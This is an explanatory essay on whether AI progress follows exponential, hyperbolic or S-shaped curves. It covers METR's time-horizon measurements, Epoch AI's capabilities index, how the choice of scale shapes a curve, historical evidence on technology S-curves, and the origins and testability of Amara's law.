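# S-curves, Amara's law and the dispute over exponential pictures of AI change

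## The curves and the quantities they describe

Many forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) take a measure of progress that has doubled at a regular pace for several years and extend the exponential trend. Critics reply that real technologies follow S-curves, which climb steeply for a while and then level off. Many also cite Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Defenders of the forecasts answer that the trends keep holding. Others think even an exponential forecast is too low, because growth over long stretches of history has been faster than exponential and because AI now helps to build its successors.

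The same data can support more than one of these views. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that they support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Understanding how both can fit requires knowing the shapes of the curves and what is plotted on the vertical axis.

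### Four kinds of growth

In linear growth, a quantity y gains the same amount every year. Its equation is dy/dt = c, where dy/dt is the rate of change of y and c is a constant. In exponential growth, the quantity gains the same percentage every year, so it grows faster as it gets larger. Its equation is dy/dt = ky, where k is a constant. Bacteria in fresh broth grow exponentially for a while.

A culture growing in broth stops growing when the broth runs out. Logistic growth, the textbook S-curve, adds such a limit to exponential growth: dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K), where y is the size of the population, r is its growth rate when small, and K is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches K, that term shrinks towards zero, and so does growth.

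Hyperbolic growth follows the equation dy/dt = ky^(1+e), where e is above zero. Dividing both sides by y gives a proportional growth rate of ky^e, which rises as y rises. The philosopher Toby Ord treats three of the four curves as one family in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In this family, the speed of growth is proportional to some power of the quantity. A power of 0 gives linear growth, 1 gives exponential growth and anything above 1 gives hyperbolic growth.

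In the table, all four curves start at 1 and begin by growing at a rate of 0.693 a year. (The logistic needs r = 0.73 to manage this, because its ceiling slows it a little from the outset.)

| Growth | Equation | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dy/dt = c | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.9 | lengthens |
| Logistic, ceiling 20 | dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K) | 3.7 | 13.4 | 19.7 | lengthens; no doubling from 10 upwards |
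| Exponential | dy/dt = ky | 4.0 | 32 | 1,024 | stays at one year |
| Hyperbolic, e = 0.1 | dy/dt = ky^(1+e) | 4.4 | 70 | 135,000 | shrinks |

After two years, the logistic curve is 8% below the exponential and the hyperbola is 11% above it. Ordinary measurement error could hide these gaps. After ten years, the largest value is almost 7,000 times the logistic value.

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. An exponential's doubling time is 0.693 divided by its growth rate k, so a quantity with a constant growth rate of 0.693 a year doubles every year. The hyperbola's first doubling takes about eleven and a half months, and each later one takes roughly 7% less time than the one before. These shrinking times add up to 14.4 years, by which point the hyperbola has doubled infinitely many times and reached infinity. Ord expects something to stop the physical process before then, and treats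 the hyperbola as a model that may fit well over a limited period. Not all superexponential growth (any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking) reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A, which eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at all times.

An S-curve's inflection point is the moment when it stops steepening. On a logistic curve this happens halfway to the ceiling, which in the table's example is at 10, just after the fourth year. At that point the quantity is growing fastest in units per year, but it has less than one doubling left.

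Charts of growth often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On this scale, an exponential is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Linear growth gets flatter, hyperbolic growth gets steeper, and logistic growth starts out almost straight and then levels off. On an ordinary scale, an exponential looks nearly flat and then suddenly steep, and the point where it seems to turn upwards depends on where the chart ends. If a quantity doubles every year, its value at year five is at 3% of the height of a chart that ends at year ten, but at the top of one that ends at year five.

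### Capability, adoption and economic effect

People use "AI progress" to refer to three different quantities. Capability is what AI systems can do, adoption is how widely and intensively people use them, and economic effect is how that use changes output. Their curves can differ greatly. The share of firms that use AI cannot pass 100%, so it has to flatten eventually, whatever happens to the technology. Capability could double in a year when hardly any firm reorganised its work, and adoption could keep rising for a decade after capability stalled, as people learned to use what they already had.

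Arguments about AI often switch from one of these quantities to another. METR's chart shows capability on software tasks, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share it often mean that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers, which is a claim about economic effect. METR's own *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects this inference, saying that an AI that can handle eight-hour tasks cannot automate all jobs, partly because most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can score. Critics make the reverse mistake if they treat flat productivity statistics, which are evidence about economic effect, as proof that capability has stopped rising.

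The switch can also happen inside a single quantity. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-derived task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is good evidence that success on tidy test tasks overstates success at real research work, but it doesn't show that the tidy-task chart is wrong about tidy tasks. Naam's claim that the internal figure is also growing more slowly matters more for the dispute over curves, because it concerns the slope and not just the level.

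### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks for the original version, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest around 30 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script, for example, takes three seconds. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, with over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, but the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

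AI systems then tried the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each system the researchers fitted the equation

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, which is what makes h the 50% horizon. (σ is the logistic curve again, but here it describes how one system's success falls with task length. It has nothing to do with growth over time.)

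Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures imply a success rate of about one in three on two-hour tasks. After fitting every system, the researchers plotted the horizons against release dates to look for a trend. They did not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not force the trend to be exponential.

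A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, and the AI itself typically finishes several times faster. That person is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, rather than the engineer who has maintained the code for years. The chance of success at a 50% horizon varies from task to task. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

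The level of the time horizon is also less certain than its trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A time horizon is meant to have no maximum, but a finite set of tasks imposes one in practice. By early 2026 the best systems could do nearly everything in METR's enlarged suite, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows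 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many ordinary benchmarks, 41 of them in its *Overview*, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability. A weak model and a much weaker one both score zero on research-level mathematics, two strong models both get nearly everything right on an easy quiz, and a new test often goes from too hard to too easy within months.

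Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (α) describes how quickly scores climb around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, but a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on one and only about 13 on the other. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. GPT-2 and a current model may share no useful test, but a chain of overlapping models and benchmarks connects them. Like METR's estimates, the fit doesn't use dates.

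Epoch AI's scale has no maximum, and its zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 therefore isn't 15% better than 130, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

### What the choice of scale does to the curve

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rises in a straight line over time. Kwa and colleagues found an exponential. Yet the two results agree. Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores to METR's horizons and obtained the conversion

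time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

which accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Under this formula, *adding* a fixed amount to C *multiplies* the horizon by a fixed factor. Their trend of 0.55 units a year multiplies it by 7.6, a doubling every four months or so. On today's ECI scale, Epoch AI puts one doubling at roughly 5 points as of the index's launch, so a steady 15 points a year would mean an eightfold increase in hours each year.

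Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that the question of whether progress is linear or exponential has no answer for capability as such. Describing growth as exponential requires a scale with a true zero and equal units, and no measure of AI capability has been shown to have them. The ECI's units are equal only because its builders assumed that σ has the right shape for every benchmark. Hours are equal units of time, but they do not seem to be equal steps in capability. If they were, the move from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would be a larger gain than all the progress AI had made before it.

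Equal multiples of human task time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons without assuming a straight-line relation between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of its human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. "The time horizon doubles every so many months" is still a definite claim that new measurements can refute, unlike "AI gets twice as capable every so many months."

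A benchmark with a top score of 100% distorts the picture more severely. Suppose capability climbs by 15 ECI points a year, from 130 to 145, 160 and 175. On the steeper benchmark in Epoch AI's example, a version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI, the equation predicts scores of about 4%, 48%, 96% and 99.8%. Those scores alone look like an S-curve, with rapid progress that then nearly stops. Measured in hours at Epoch AI's exchange rate, the same three years bring a 512-fold increase. The scores level off because the test has a maximum, so they don't show that capability has plateaued. As Ge and colleagues note, capped scores cannot establish exponential growth either.

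Changing the scale can make growth look straight or curved, but it cannot hide a real plateau. If the ECI stopped rising, the time horizon calculated from it would also go flat, because the conversion formula always maps the same capability to the same number of hours. A flat curve shows that growth has stopped only if the test is still hard enough to register further improvement.

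## The case that technologies follow S-curves

Growth tends to use up the resources it depends on. Bacteria exhaust their nutrients, a new product runs out of first-time buyers, and engineers find the easy improvements before the hard ones. People who expect AI to follow an S-curve argue from this general pattern, so they don't need evidence that AI is slowing down today. They need only claim that something will run out, and they criticize forecasters who extend an exponential without explaining why nothing will run out first.

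### From populations to machines

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838. Thomas Malthus had argued that an unchecked population grows exponentially, and Verhulst added a ceiling, the largest number of people a country can support. He couldn't observe that number, so he had to infer it from census figures for a population that was still growing.

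Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, used the same mathematics for one technology replacing another. If f is the new technology's share of the market, then

df/dt = kf(1 − f)

which is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1. The ratio of new to old, f/(1 − f), grows exponentially under this equation, although the share itself does not. Suppose detergent has a tenth of a market, soap has the rest, and the ratio between them doubles every two years. Over twelve years detergent's share goes from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78% and 88%. Fisher and Pry reported that the model fitted a wide variety of real substitutions "remarkably well". Here nobody has to guess the ceiling, because no product can take more than the whole market.

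The management consultant Richard Foster applied the S-curve to performance rather than market share in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. In his account, a technology improves slowly while engineers master it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, and established firms lose to newcomers because they stay on the old curve too long. Unlike market share, the speed of an aircraft or the strength of a fibre has no maximum set by arithmetic, so the forecaster must infer one, as Verhulst did. Foster also put cumulative research effort, rather than years, on the horizontal axis. A technology with falling returns to effort can still improve steadily from year to year if spending on it rises fast enough.

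Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, went further than Foster. In the early 2000s he argued that the world's overall pace of change was near the middle of a logistic curve and would soon start to fall, which would rule out a technological singularity. Vaclav Smil is more cautious in *Growth* (2019). According to a review in Physics World, he thinks that growth curves predict repeatable processes such as bacterial growth well, but predict cities, economies and civilisations badly. He complains that enthusiasts mistake a technology's early improvements for the start of an exponential, when most technologies advance in steps. His warning about extrapolating from a few early points applies to any curve, including Modis's logistic.

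### Why growth slows

Some limits come from physics or chemistry. For example, a reaction cannot yield more of a product than its ingredients allow. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, retells one of Foster's cases, in which two processes competed to make the industrial chemical phthalic anhydride. The process that started from naphthalene was more efficient at first, but the one that started from orthoxylene had a higher theoretical maximum and gained more from each unit of research. Monsanto, which had backed naphthalene, eventually licensed the orthoxylene process.

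Engineers may run out of easy gains long before a technology reaches a hard limit. Ayres compares a breakthrough to the opening of new land. The first arrivals build up methods and knowledge that everyone can use, so the return on research rises. Then the best ideas are taken, like the best plots, and the return falls. This shift from positive to negative feedback is enough to produce both bends of the S.

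As returns fall, each improvement costs more. Ayres says that good figures on this are scarce, but he gives two sets, one of them for rayon tyre cord, the fibre that reinforces tyres. The first $60 million that companies spent on it raised its performance by 800%, the next $15 million added 25%, and the last $25 million added 5%. Per million dollars, that is a compound gain of about 3.7%, then 1.5%, then 0.2%. By the end of this spending, nylon was already better.

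Progress in petrol refining was less tidy. The first process for breaking heavy oil down into petrol cost $92,000 to develop and came into use in 1913. Three later processes cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved the fuel's performance by 22%, 35% and 25%. After 1942 its performance stopped improving. For about thirty years, the percentage gains stayed fairly steady while the cost of each one rose. Steady percentage gains produce exponential growth, so performance can keep growing exponentially for a long time even as each gain becomes more expensive.

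A finite pool of users limits a technology's sales before it limits performance. Communications of the ACM describes total adoptions of most technologies as an S-curve that flattens when the market is full; the telegraph's market took from 1839 to about 1920 to fill. Once the market is full, manufacturers compete on price, settle on standard designs and buy machinery that can make only those designs. Any real change to the product would then mean scrapping the machinery. Ayres takes this account from William Abernathy, who called it the "productivity dilemma" in his work on the car industry.

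The remaining reason progress slows is that the incentive to continue falls, which can happen even when further improvement gets no harder. How much people will pay for an improvement depends on whether it crosses a threshold that matters to them. Ayres gives the example of large-scale steelmaking, which needs a furnace at about 1,540°C. Raising the temperature from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was worth little because it made nothing new possible. Going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth a fortune, and several inventors pursued it at once. Another 50 degrees would again have been worth much less.

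### The airspeed record

The record for the fastest aircraft shows several of these brakes. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) attacks the use of S-curves against AI forecasts but grants that the aircraft record fits one. He reads the record as three or four generations of engine, each of which engineers improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it.

The first aeroplanes used propellers, which lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound. Adding engine power is an inefficient way to overcome this. A piston-engined Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939, and piston-engined propeller aircraft have added little more than a tenth to that speed since. Jet engines have no exposed blades, and a jet passed 970 km/h in 1945. The American SR-71 spy plane set the current record of about 3,530 km/h in 1976. Its engines were turbojets that at full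 speed worked partly as ramjets, which use the aircraft's own motion to compress the incoming air.

Alexander attributes that final ceiling to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. Physics did not set it, since the X-15, a rocket plane, had already flown twice as fast in 1967. The X-15 did not qualify for the same record because a bomber carried it into the air.

The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off much lower, because flying faster was possible but cost too much. Near the speed of sound, turbulence grows sharply and each gain in speed takes disproportionately more power. Concorde flew faster than sound but, by Ayres's account, burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as slower airliners. It lost money even with premium fares and large government subsidies. The columnist Gautam Mukunda observes in *AI Is Hitting the Sweet Part of the S-Curve*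 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) that airliners today fly barely faster than they did in 1958. Air traffic grew by 14% a year for two decades after jets became fast and cheap enough for ordinary travellers, and now grows at a fraction of that rate.

Forecasters of both kinds would have misjudged the airspeed record. Someone who saw the speed of propeller aircraft levelling off in 1939 and took that as the limit for all aircraft would have been too low by a factor of more than four. Someone who extended the jet-age trend from 1945 to 1976 would have expected a record of about 28,000 km/h by 2026, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. To do better, a forecaster needed to know about the limits on propeller blade tips and about defence budgets, which the curve did not show.

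### The charge against exponential forecasts of AI

Anyone who forecasts exponential growth assumes that no limit will slow it before the forecast ends. If METR's original seven-month doubling time held for another five years, the length of task that AI systems can complete would grow about 380-fold, and everything the doublings depend on would have to remain available and worth paying for throughout. Critics say that forecasters seldom argue for this assumption and instead point out that the trend has held so far.

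A commenter on the essay *All exponentials are eventually S-curves* argues that S-curves make modelling more honest. Everyone knows that an exponential will fail at some point, but the equation doesn't show where. An S-curve will probably be wrong too, but whoever draws one has to specify a ceiling, and when the curve fails they can see which assumption was mistaken.

People who apply the S-curve argument to AI expect different ceilings. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* makes the general case, citing world population and the number of scientific papers as long exponential trends that have begun to slow. Keller (2026) expects three limits on progress: the rate at which society can absorb new technology, the cost of developing it, and an upper limit on the technology itself. Only the last is plainly a limit on capability, and Keller calls it speculation. Mukunda, in the Advisor Perspectives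 column, places AI on the steep part of its curve and predicts a ceiling later, because intelligence is only of limited help with many problems. That is mainly a ceiling on economic effect, so AI systems could keep getting more intelligent for years after the added intelligence stopped producing economic gains.

The anonymous blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes a set of charts by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had described AI's progress as exponential. One of his fitted curves, for a test that compares AI with human professionals, had a doubling time of 237 days and would pass the maximum score of 100% in April 2026. This is a valid objection to the fitted curve. The post then treats the flattening scores as evidence that AI itself is improving logistically, but capped scores cannot show this.

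Its remarks on cost deserve more attention. On a benchmark of pencil puzzles, the top-scoring model cost $8.08 per attempt and the runner-up $5.07, while a much weaker one cost 28 cents. If better scores come mostly from spending more, AI is on the same path as petrol refining. But OpenAI's o1, an older model, cost 83 cents per attempt and did worse than the 28-cent one, so the models had also become more efficient.

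Ge and colleagues make the most careful version of the argument in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). They fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its inflection point had already passed. They say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call for stricter ways of evaluating forecasts.

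That restraint also leaves them open to Alexander's reply. He agrees that every exponential ends, but it need not end just when somebody is analysing it. Anyone who says that AI will level off before a particular point therefore also needs an argument, with a mechanism and some numbers. This seems right to methodologically cautious readers on either side, since "something will run out" is compatible with a ceiling just above today's systems and with one a thousand times higher. Airspeed levelled off because buyers stopped wanting more of it at the price, so a critic who relies on that mechanism has to explain why buyers would stop wanting more capable AI.

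### Whether technologies really follow the curve

The argument so far assumes that technologies usually follow an S-curve. Clayton Christensen, later known for his theory of disruptive innovation, checked this assumption against the history of the disk-drive industry in two 1992 papers. The first covered components, such as the heads that read and write data. Christensen found that progress flattened at particular firms rather than across the whole industry, and that some firms got far more out of a component technology than others did. Managers could cause the plateau they expected by deciding that a technology was mature and moving their researchers elsewhere.

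*Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992) dealt with new architectures, or new ways of putting components together, such as smaller drives. Christensen found that newcomers had Foster's "attacker's advantage" in architectures but not in components. The smaller drives at first held less data than the larger ones and sold to customers who cared more about size. On a chart of storage capacity, they would have looked inferior until they took over the market.

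In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether technologies from several markets followed S-curves. They found long periods with no improvement, broken by large jumps. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, did not improve for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, which kept improving every few years. Gas discharge then improved sharply and regained the lead. An analyst who had fitted an S-curve during those 20 years would have wrongly concluded that gas discharge had reached its limit.

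In a larger study, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues collected 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies, including lamps, batteries, printers and computer memory. They withheld the last five years of each series and tested how well competing models predicted them. Their own model, "Step And Wait", predicts flat stretches and sudden jumps, while another predicts no change. The table shows the typical factor by which each model's predictions missed, converted from the logarithmic errors in the paper. The right-hand column shows results for versions that also used information such as the technology's age and the number of its rivals.

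| Model | Performance history only | With extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.57 | 1.35 |
| Logistic | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| No change | 1.27 | – |
| Step And Wait | 1.22 | 1.14 |

The logistic model beat the exponential on performance history alone, which is some support for the S-curve view, but the advantage disappeared once both models had the extra information. Assuming no change at all beat both models, which is also awkward for the S-curve view. But five years is a short test, and assuming no change works well for a technology like the incandescent bulb, for which the estimated wait between improvements was nearly 20 years, compared with 15 months for magnetic storage.

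Measured performance rises in jumps partly because Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, and that record can change only when somebody launches something better. A smooth curve might still fit the underlying progress. That defence works for magnetic storage, where the steps are short, but not for a lamp whose performance didn't improve for two decades.

Together, these studies make it hard to argue that performance follows a logistic curve in the sense that someone could fit the equation to the early years and predict the ceiling. The evidence for the logistic is strongest for market shares, where the ceiling is known in advance. Ayres had anticipated this problem. He noted that real curves are often lopsided and that most of the equations people fit to them have no theoretical basis, but he thought the exact formula mattered much less than the general pattern of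 acceleration followed by maturity. On his account, a technology advances until it meets a barrier, then stalls, and advances again if someone breaks through. The 20-year stall in gas-discharge lighting fits this account. (Ray Kurzweil starts from a similar succession of curves and concludes that they join into a continuing exponential.) *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach to AI and models its development as several logistic waves instead of one.

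This weaker claim is less useful for forecasting, because a flat stretch can be either a ceiling or a pause before further improvement, and a forecaster who sees one can't tell which it is. In Sood and colleagues' data, newer technologies also improve faster than older ones, so a field can speed up while its individual technologies stall. Ayres himself misjudged a flat stretch in AI. In 1987 he listed computer chess among the problems whose difficulty experts had underestimated. He wrote that the best programs were still well below the best players, that their progress had slowed, and that nobody was still predicting when they would close the gap. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

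## Amara's law and why it might hold

Ayres believed experts had expected too much of chess programs, and in correcting for this he expected too little. According to Amara's law, people often make both mistakes about new technology, first expecting too much and then too little.

### Where the saying comes from

Roy Amara (1925–2007) was a systems engineer who worked at the Stanford Research Institute and later became president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. *Amara's Law*, an entry on the curiosities website Futility Closet, dates his wording to 1978 but names no publication. *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, by the science writer Matt Ridley, includes a recollection by Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984. Saffo couldn't name a publication either. He thought Amara had phrased the idea long before they met,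 and guessed that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. Someone else later called it a law. Amara considered it an observation and was a little uncomfortable having his name on it.

A similar saying was in print by 1965. In *Libraries of the Future*, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider wrote that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. He called this a "modern maxim", so he wasn't claiming it as his own. Bill Gates gave a version that used two years and ten years in the afterword to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*. WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, credits Gates only with that wording.

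Licklider's and Gates's versions are documented, but Amara's authorship rests mostly on the memory of a colleague and friend. Amara may have been Licklider's source, or both may have picked up an idea already in circulation. Saffo himself thought vaguer forms of the idea went back to the early 1900s, and credited Amara with stating it crisply and applying it to business forecasting.

### Frictions and accumulation

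The economist Shane Greenstein explains the two halves of the law separately in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (June 2026). He attributes the early overestimate to frictions that engineers overlook. Even after a product works in the laboratory, its buyers still have to follow their procurement rules, check compatibility, train staff and win over those who like their existing routines.

Designers also misjudge what users want. VideaHealth, for example, sells dentists software that finds cavities in X-rays. The dentists didn't mind the help, but the coloured overlay on the image won them over because they could show it to patients who might otherwise go home without a filling. The company learned this from dentists and changed its design.

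Digital music had a harder start. The MP3 format made music files small enough to send across networks, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them. But there were no suitable licences or workable ways to pay. Revenues were falling and the industry was in court, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that the technology's impact had been exaggerated. A later format, AAC, came with more predictable licensing, and Apple used it for the iPod and iTunes. Over the next two decades, streaming changed how people produce, distribute and find music.

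Greenstein argues that people underestimate a technology's long-run effects because changes accumulate once people overcome the frictions. Thousands of firms experiment at the same time and copy whatever works, and new infrastructure such as broadband makes further businesses possible. He argues that nobody in 1995 could have designed the commercial internet of 2025, because no single person or firm had the necessary knowledge and much of it didn't exist yet. He attributes both errors to technologists concentrating on the technology and neglecting the economy that has to absorb it.

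Greenstein explains the early error more convincingly than the late one. Frictions cause delays, so a forecaster who overlooks them will be too optimistic about timing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a similar bias in 1979, the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own projects will take. The late error is harder to derive, because failing to foresee *which* effects a technology will have is different from underestimating their total size. Someone in 1995 could have missed streaming and still expected too much of the internet. Greenstein's argument works for forecasters who count only the uses they can think of, but not for an investor who assumes that something enormous will turn up.

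The frictions Greenstein describes slow adoption and economic effects rather than capability. His account is therefore a reason to expect economic gains to arrive late, as the productivity J-curve also implies, but not to doubt METR's time horizons.

### A straight line and a curve

Amara's law can also follow from geometry alone. Suppose people expect a technology's effect to grow by the same amount every year, but its growth actually starts slowly and then speeds up. An unchanged forecast can then be too high at first and too low later.

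For example, let 100 points be the largest effect that a technology will ever have. People expect it to gain 4 points a year. Its actual effect is logistic, with a growth rate of 0.4 and its midpoint at year 12:

effect = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.4(t − 12)))

where t is the number of years since the start.

| Year | Expected effect | Actual effect | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 14 too high |
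| 10 | 40 | 31 | 9 too high |
| 15 | 60 | 77 | 17 too low |
| 20 | 80 | 96 | 16 too low |

At year 5 the technology has delivered less than a third of what people expected, and sceptics seem to be right. Its actual effect overtakes the expected one shortly before year 12, when it is growing by 10 points a year, two and a half times the expected rate.

People who revise their forecasts after an early disappointment can do even worse. Someone who extended the pace of the first 5 years, a gain of 6 points, would expect about 23 points at year 20, when the actual figure is 96. The original forecast, which seemed too high at year 5, would have been much closer.

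Amara's law supports patience with a technology that has disappointed people early on, but not the conclusion that its effects will be small in the end. Anyone who cites the law to argue that people expect too much of AI this year must also accept that people expect too little of it in the long run.

Amara's pattern depends on the slope of the line people expect as well as the shape of the curve. If people had expected 6 points a year, their forecasts for the four dates would have been 30, 60, 90 and 120, all too high. If they had expected 1 point a year, all four would have been too low. A curved path makes the pattern possible, but it appears only when expectations start above the curve and later fall below it.

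Evidence for Amara's law is not evidence that a technology will level off. Exponentials and hyperbolas also start out shallow and steepen, so a straight-line forecast can fail against them in the same way as against an S-curve. The S-curve is the only one of the three on which the pattern eventually reverses. In the example, the line passes the curve again just before year 25 and then rises above the ceiling, so anyone still extending it is again expecting too much.

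This is a problem for critics who use Amara's law and the S-curve together against exponential forecasts. If growth turns out to be logistic, an exponential forecast, unlike a straight-line one, is nearly right at first and much too high later, which is the opposite of Amara's pattern. Both objections can be right only if they are about different forecasters or different quantities. For instance, a critic might say that AI's capability will level off sooner than exponential forecasters think, but that its economic effects will still end up larger than most businesses expect.

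### Why the law is hard to test

Amara's version doesn't define the short or long run in years. For Licklider the short run was one year and for Gates it was two, while both took ten years as the long run. Ridley thinks people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years, too little over its first 20, and get it about right at 15. So after ten years, a technology should have exceeded expectations according to Licklider and Gates, but disappointed people according to Ridley.

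Ridley's own examples don't keep to his timetable. He starts counting for the internet in 1984, when William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* imagined a world of linked computers, though a novel is an odd choice of forecast. He says this vision looked overrated 15 years later, when the dotcom bubble burst, but by his rule people should have been judging it about right by then. Neural networks, the technique behind current AI, had by his account existed in rudimentary form since the 1960s. They were only on the brink of something special about half a century later, when he wrote, after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten champions at the board game Go. Almost any successful technology can fit the rule if there is enough freedom to choose the starting date.

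He is more convincing on the mood that follows a disappointment. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. When George Stephenson began assembling his first locomotive in 1814, most people had dismissed steam locomotives as clever but impractical. Both cases show people underestimating a technology after its early promise had faded. But we remember them because the sceptics were wrong, and we don't retell the stories of sceptics who dismissed technologies that then failed.

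The same selection affects the law as a whole. Its usual examples are electricity, railways and the internet, which all succeeded on a huge scale. If a technology fails altogether, people overestimated it in both the short run and the long run. Aviation is a milder case of long-run overestimation, since any forecast that extended the jet-age trend in the airspeed record beyond 1976 would have been too high ever since. To find out how often Amara's pattern occurs, a researcher would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed.

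It's also hard to say what would count against the law. If a technology disappoints people after ten years, that confirms the first half. If it still disappoints after 30, a believer can reply that the long run hasn't arrived yet. A fair test needs forecasts written in advance, with dates and quantities, like the scored forecasts that now exist for AI. To his credit, Ridley did commit himself on self-driving cars, predicting that ten years after his column there would be many reports of how far they had fallen short, and that ten years after that such pessimism would look foolish.

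### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known idea related to Amara's law is the hype cycle, a chart of expectations over time that Jackie Fenn drew in 1995 at the technology consultancy Gartner. After an initial trigger, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover along a "slope of enlightenment" and settle on a "plateau of productivity". Fenn's curve combines a bell-shaped curve of enthusiasm with an S-curve of improving performance. Gartner says the full cycle commonly takes three to five years and acknowledges that some innovations "fall off along the way".

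Amara's law compares expectations with effects, whereas the hype cycle tracks only expectations. The hype cycle also says that expectations will slump and then recover, but Amara's law doesn't require this. In the worked example, people expected 4 points a year throughout, and they still overestimated the effect in the short run and underestimated it in the long run.

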